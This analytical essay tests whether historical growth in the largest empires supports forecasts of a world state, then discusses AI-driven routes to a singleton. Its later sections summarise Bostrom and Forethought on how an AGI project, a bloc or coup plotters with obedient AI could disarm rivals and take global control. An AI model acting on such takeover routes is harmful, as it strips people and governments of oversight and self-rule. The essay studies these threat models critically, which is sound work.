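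To explain the travel limit, Marchetti and Ausubel suggest that men in early communities reset their hierarchies every 28 days, in step with women's fertility, and that subjects still have to renew their submission to a ruler this often. They call this "a daring anthropological leap". The limit could hold without this biological explanation, because slow messages make distant provinces hard to control.

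If the rule is right, better transport immediately raises the maximum size of an empire. Aircraft can reach any place on Earth in less than two weeks, so the maximum is now the whole planet. Marchetti and Ausubel note that multinational companies are already global and bring their top managers together every month, and they expect politics to follow more slowly, within a couple of generations.

The rule fits some of Marchetti and Ausubel's own cases badly. They give Persian relay riders a speed of 500 kilometres a day, which would cover 7,000 kilometres in 14 days. But couriers took a week to go from Susa to Sardis, near the western end of the empire, although the remotest areas took about 15 days. The British and Spanish empires exceeded the limit. Both used viceroys to govern territory too far away to reach in time, which Marchetti and Ausubel describe as a weak and dangerous solution,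 yet the British Empire was the largest in history. More fundamentally, a limit on size does not cause growth. Aircraft had brought the whole world within two weeks' travel by the middle of the twentieth century, but the largest polity has since become smaller.

Marchetti and Ausubel also fitted a logistic curve to the growth of each empire, which is a different use of the curve from Hart's. Persia, for example, took 65 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its final extent, growing fastest around 546 BC. The ceiling in the Persian fit is the size at which Persia stopped growing, about 5.5 million square kilometres, so the fit could not be used to predict that the Islamic Caliphate would reach 11 million twelve centuries later. A forecast of world government needs to explain the increase from one empire's ceiling to the next.

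*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* (2007) separates these two kinds of growth. In the normal cycle, large polities rise and fall around a typical size. Occasionally the largest polity grows to about twice the previous maximum. The paper calls this an upsweep if the larger size becomes normal and a surge if the size later falls back. Chase-Dunn and Inoue report 24 upsweeps in five world regions since the early Bronze Age. They attribute the long-term growth of polities to these rare events, which cannot be dated from a curve fitted to one empire.

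Empires have also not lasted longer as the record area has grown, so a date for the first world state does not imply that the state would be permanent. Taagepera measured how long 78 large polities stayed above half their stable maximum size. The median was 130 years, with no trend over five millennia and no apparent connection to size. A world state would have no foreign enemies, which might help it survive, but many large empires broke up from within.

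### The forecasts after the British and Soviet break-ups

Naroll's forecast was the first to fail its test. In 1967 he assumed there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Russia, still the largest country, kept 17.1 of its 22.3 million square kilometres. Taagepera remarked that someone could have made the same assumption about the British Empire seventy years earlier. Without a guaranteed minimum size, the largest state can shrink as well as grow, which greatly weakens Naroll's reason for expecting a world state so early.

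Carneiro's count has also moved away from 1, because decolonization created dozens of new states and the Soviet break-up turned one state into fifteen. Even before the Soviet Union fell, Chase-Dunn pointed out that decolonization had reduced the average size of sovereign states. He also criticized Carneiro's method for ignoring the smaller ups and downs, the step-like pattern of the growth, and how political integration differs between types of society.

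The effective number by area rose from 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its peak, to 19 in 1990 and 24 in 1995. Taagepera's fitted line falls from 33 to 29 over the same seventy years, so land was still slightly more concentrated in 1995 than the long-term trend would suggest. The rise is therefore consistent with his model if the break-ups since 1925 only undid an unusual concentration. But the model is very hard to refute, because the effective number could rise to about 290 and still be within a factor of 10 of the line.

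The reversal may be more than a fluctuation. Gleditsch criticizes the 2024 book for not discussing the norm of territorial integrity, under which states since 1945 have generally not recognized conquest as a way to gain land. Apart from a few mergers, no large state has grown substantially since then, and he considers further splits more likely than large expansions. Chase-Dunn and Inoue trace resistance to a single empire back to before 1945. The Netherlands and Britain grew rich from trade, finance and distant colonies without needing to conquer their neighbours. Britain, and later the United States, could instead organize coalitions against states that tried to conquer theirs, such as Napoleonic France and twentieth-century Germany. If these explanations are right, conquest no longer works as it did for most of the 5,000 years covered by the fitted lines.

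Taagepera answers that large states now survive the break-up of empires. Between 500 BC and AD 1600, the effective number repeatedly rose to nearly 1,000 when empires collapsed. Since 1800 it has stayed below 30. Six of the fifteen largest polities in history existed in 1997, namely Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia. He calculated that the number would remain below 30 even if Russia lost its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. For the world to return to the fragmentation of 1500, all six would have to break into several pieces at about the same time.

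This is good evidence against a return to a world of small polities, but stable large states could also block further unification. Taagepera himself saw good reasons to doubt that polities would keep growing, including the lack of empty land to claim. He wrote that "extrapolation is not prediction" and that any extrapolation is highly speculative without a quantitative model of the mechanisms behind the trend, which nobody had yet produced. Until someone did, he could only recommend using all the available history and extrapolating "very skeptically".

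## How far the trend bears on forecasts of a single world power through AI

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom extended a similar trend without fitting a curve. He described social organization growing from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and then to multinational organizations, regional alliances and other international bodies. He argued that this trend points to a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. Bostrom thought a singleton was more likely than not to form eventually, but gave no date.

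Bostrom takes the trend from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero* (1999). He does not cite Hart, Taagepera or Carneiro, and recent papers on AI and world power from the research organization Forethought do not discuss them. Bostrom and Forethought appear to share the earlier writers' reasoning without having been influenced by them. A half-joking forum post, *One World Government by 2150*, also uses Hart's method, extrapolating from a list of record-breaking elections.

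Bostrom's sequence switches partway through from counting sovereign units, such as nation states, to counting alliances and international organizations, whose members usually keep their sovereignty. If he had counted only sovereign units, the latest step would have been from colonial empires to a larger number of smaller states. The broader sequence lets him count the United Nations as progress, which he could not do with a series based on area, but it has no unit of measurement that would show whether the trend has slowed or reversed.

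### Singletons without a world government

A world government is only one kind of singleton. Bostrom's other examples include a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. The machine might limit itself to guaranteeing security, so discreetly that people would hardly notice it, and a historical atlas could still show about 190 states.

A government can also rule the whole Earth without being a singleton, for example if independent space colonies are close enough to threaten it. Nominal rule is not enough either. The Mongol Empire's record area includes the autonomous Golden Horde, so even inside the empire's borders, its rulers lacked the control that Bostrom's definition requires.

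Writers on AI sometimes treat a singleton and a world government as the same thing. The forum post *Singleton*, for example, uses "a singleton" as another name for a single world government. Data on political areas can provide some evidence about a world government, but very little about the other kinds of singleton.

The historical trend toward larger empires does not suggest that a single world power, or singleton, would last. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be permanently stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could suppress every internal challenge. Past empires have not become more durable as they have become larger, so permanence would have to come from the new technology.

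### From larger polities to a singleton through AI

Getting from the historical trend to a forecast about AI takes four claims:

| Claim | Support from the area data | What else the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| The largest polities have grown | Strong over 5,000 years, despite the decline since 1925 | Nothing |
| Growth will continue until one polity holds nearly all the land | Weak, because the ceiling is an assumption | A reason for states to merge or conquer one another |
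| That polity will control what it holds | None, because area includes nominal rule | Evidence about administration, surveillance and force |
| AI will cause this | None | A mechanism that gives one agency a decisive lead or persuades states to unite |

Most arguments that AI could lead to a single world power do not depend on the historical trend. Bostrom, for example, argued separately from the trend that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to prevent others from catching up. This could happen even if the largest polities had been shrinking for 5,000 years. He also wrote that people might consent to a singleton if a catastrophe, such as a war with weapons of mass destruction, convinced them that they needed one. The League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars. But he noted that some technologies, such as cryptography, work against centralized control.

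### How one AI project could take control

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can, might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project has to decide what rules its AI will follow, and the obvious choice is to give its own governing board the final say. The board then also controls the systems that the AI later builds. If AI research accelerates enough to produce superintelligence quickly, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone from building a rival system.

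Forethought describes this scenario as speculative. The outcome depends on how fast the acceleration is, how long it lasts and whether the project can sustain it without outside suppliers. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its government starts with far more force and can take it over. Other countries could threaten a government project with war, or withhold parts needed to make computer chips, unless they receive a copy of the AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to stop. In this scenario, the project gains power by controlling the AI and need not hold any territory at that point.

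### How one country could outgrow the others

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the fact that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep the same shares of world output. AGI could change this by letting a country turn output into more labour, in the form of AI systems and robots, which then produce more output. A larger economy would grow faster. The paper models output Y as

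Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so it is proportional to the size of the economy.

Suppose one country starts with 60 percent of world output and all the others form a trading bloc with 40 percent. When the country's output has grown 16-fold, the bloc's has grown 2.7-fold, and the country's share is 90 percent. When the country's output has grown 196-fold, its share is 99 percent. A country that starts below half loses share if the others trade with one another, because their combined economy is larger and grows faster.

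The United States produces about 25 percent of world output. Forethought suggests that a lead in AI could raise this above half, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent. The comparison works only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since a 25 percent share cannot grow eightfold. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, a share of 73 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

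The biggest doubt is whether the leader could keep its technology to itself. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American companies would also compete to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so much of the new machinery would be built there. Blocking this would take a large government effort and make the leader poorer in the short run. Forethought thinks the effort is most likely to come from an American-led bloc that extends existing controls on chip exports, or from a small group that seizes power in a coup and uses obedient AI systems to run the government and the economy.

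A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that secrets will become easier to keep once AI systems replace human researchers, because no humans will know enough to leak them. That would protect research, but foreign buyers could still take products apart to learn how they work.

The same reasoning might discourage a bloc from trying to outgrow the rest. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer to keep the existing balance of power. However, a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop its own regions from breaking away.

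Even a company might outgrow the rest of the world, though Forethought considers this unlikely. In one example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before rivals catch up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in time, the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that capital would double only about once a year just after AGI, but adds in a later note that faster doubling is more plausible if AI software has already improved rapidly by then.

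None of these routes requires a larger territory on Earth. The United States could produce 99 percent of world output within its present borders, which contain about 7 percent of the world's land. Space might provide unclaimed territory, which the Earth now largely lacks. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that used a temporary lead to claim most of the rest could make its lead permanent. Taagepera's ceiling of 133 million square kilometres leaves out these gains.

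### The old rate or a break

If AI affects states much as earlier technologies did, a world state this century is unlikely. Russia, the largest country, holds about 13 percent of the Earth's land. To reach 90 percent by 2100 on a logistic curve with all land as the ceiling, it would need a growth constant r of 0.056 a year. That is about 50 times the steepest rate in the worked fit, the line from Egypt to Britain. The largest polity today is also smaller than the largest in 1925, despite aircraft, radio and computers.

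But that long-run rate is a poor guide to how fast a single state can expand. Persia took 65 years to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its final extent, which gives an r of 0.068, faster than the hypothetical Russia. The slow part of the historical trend was the rise in the size at which empires stopped growing. *Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses* compares this with cities, which seem to reach a maximum size that none can exceed until conditions change. One city then grows past that maximum, and others catch up with it without growing much larger.

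AI could be a change like those behind Hart's compound surges and Taagepera's three steps. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. If that meant a century of progress every five years, and if the size of states depended only on technology, the point that Taagepera and Nemčok's area trend reaches in 4400 would arrive by about 2145. The progress expected by 2600, before which Taagepera thought a world state highly unlikely, would arrive by about 2055. Both assumptions are very generous. For the 2145 date to hold, the acceleration would have to last through 24 centuries' worth of progress, and politics would have to keep pace.

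Economists face a similar choice between trends. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in total world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. His explanation is that for most of history, higher output led to more people, capital and technology, which raised output further, but this feedback weakened when richer societies began having fewer children. If so, a substitute for human labour that increases with output could restart the acceleration. Nobody has an equally good explanation for the size of states, so the area data alone can't show whether AI would start another surge.

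Evidence about growth rates would help more. If one country always grows faster than the rest of the world by a constant rate r, its share s of world output follows

ds/dt = r s(1 − s)

which is Hart's logistic equation with a ceiling of 100 percent. Here the mechanism behind the curve is clear, unlike in Hart's series of empires. In Forethought's model the difference in growth rates widens over time, so the leader's share would rise even faster.

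The size of r matters a great deal. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists two 2023 estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth: 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The table assumes, unlike those forecasts, that the United States alone gets the extra growth and keeps it permanently. The last row uses Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, 30 percent a year, and assumes 3 percent elsewhere.

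| Difference in annual growth | From 25 to 50 percent of world output | From 25 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 percentage points | 73 years | 220 years |
| 2.8 percentage points | 39 years | 118 years |
| 27 percentage points | 4 years | 12 years |

The area series has no observations from a world with AGI, so it fits equally well with the view that the old rate will hold and the view that AI will break it. Expecting a break requires evidence that the acceleration will be large and lasting, and that one project or bloc can keep the gains. The old rate is more likely to hold if there is evidence that AI will add only modestly to growth, or that rivals will copy it quickly or can still force the leader to share it.

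Chase-Dunn and Inoue give another reason the past pattern might stall. The leading power has become larger relative to the rest of the system with each change of leadership, but they see no single state large enough to replace the declining United States. AI-driven growth could create one, or reverse the American decline, without any change in borders.

### US–China talks and the area series

The United States and China have so far dealt with AI through agreements that leave both fully sovereign. Their officials first met to discuss it in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

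China and the United States agreed to a new dialogue on AI during President Trump's visit to China in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). They held the first session in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After a summit later that month, they announced further talks and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still uses "AI".

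Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying this first to "any military decisions" and then only to major operations, a much narrower promise. In the same week, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. A bloc trying to outgrow its rivals would need controls like these.

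These agreements do not affect an area series, because they move no borders and leave each government sovereign. Even a much stronger treaty, one that let a joint agency inspect and shut down every large data centre in the world, would leave Taagepera's measurements unchanged. The measurements already omit a lot of cooperation. Since 1945 the number of states has risen, which looks like fragmentation on a map, but more and more of them have joined a common system of trade rules.

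A complete union of the United States and China would put the two leading AI powers under one government without setting a record for area. It would cover about 19 million square kilometres, less than the Soviet Union did in 1975.
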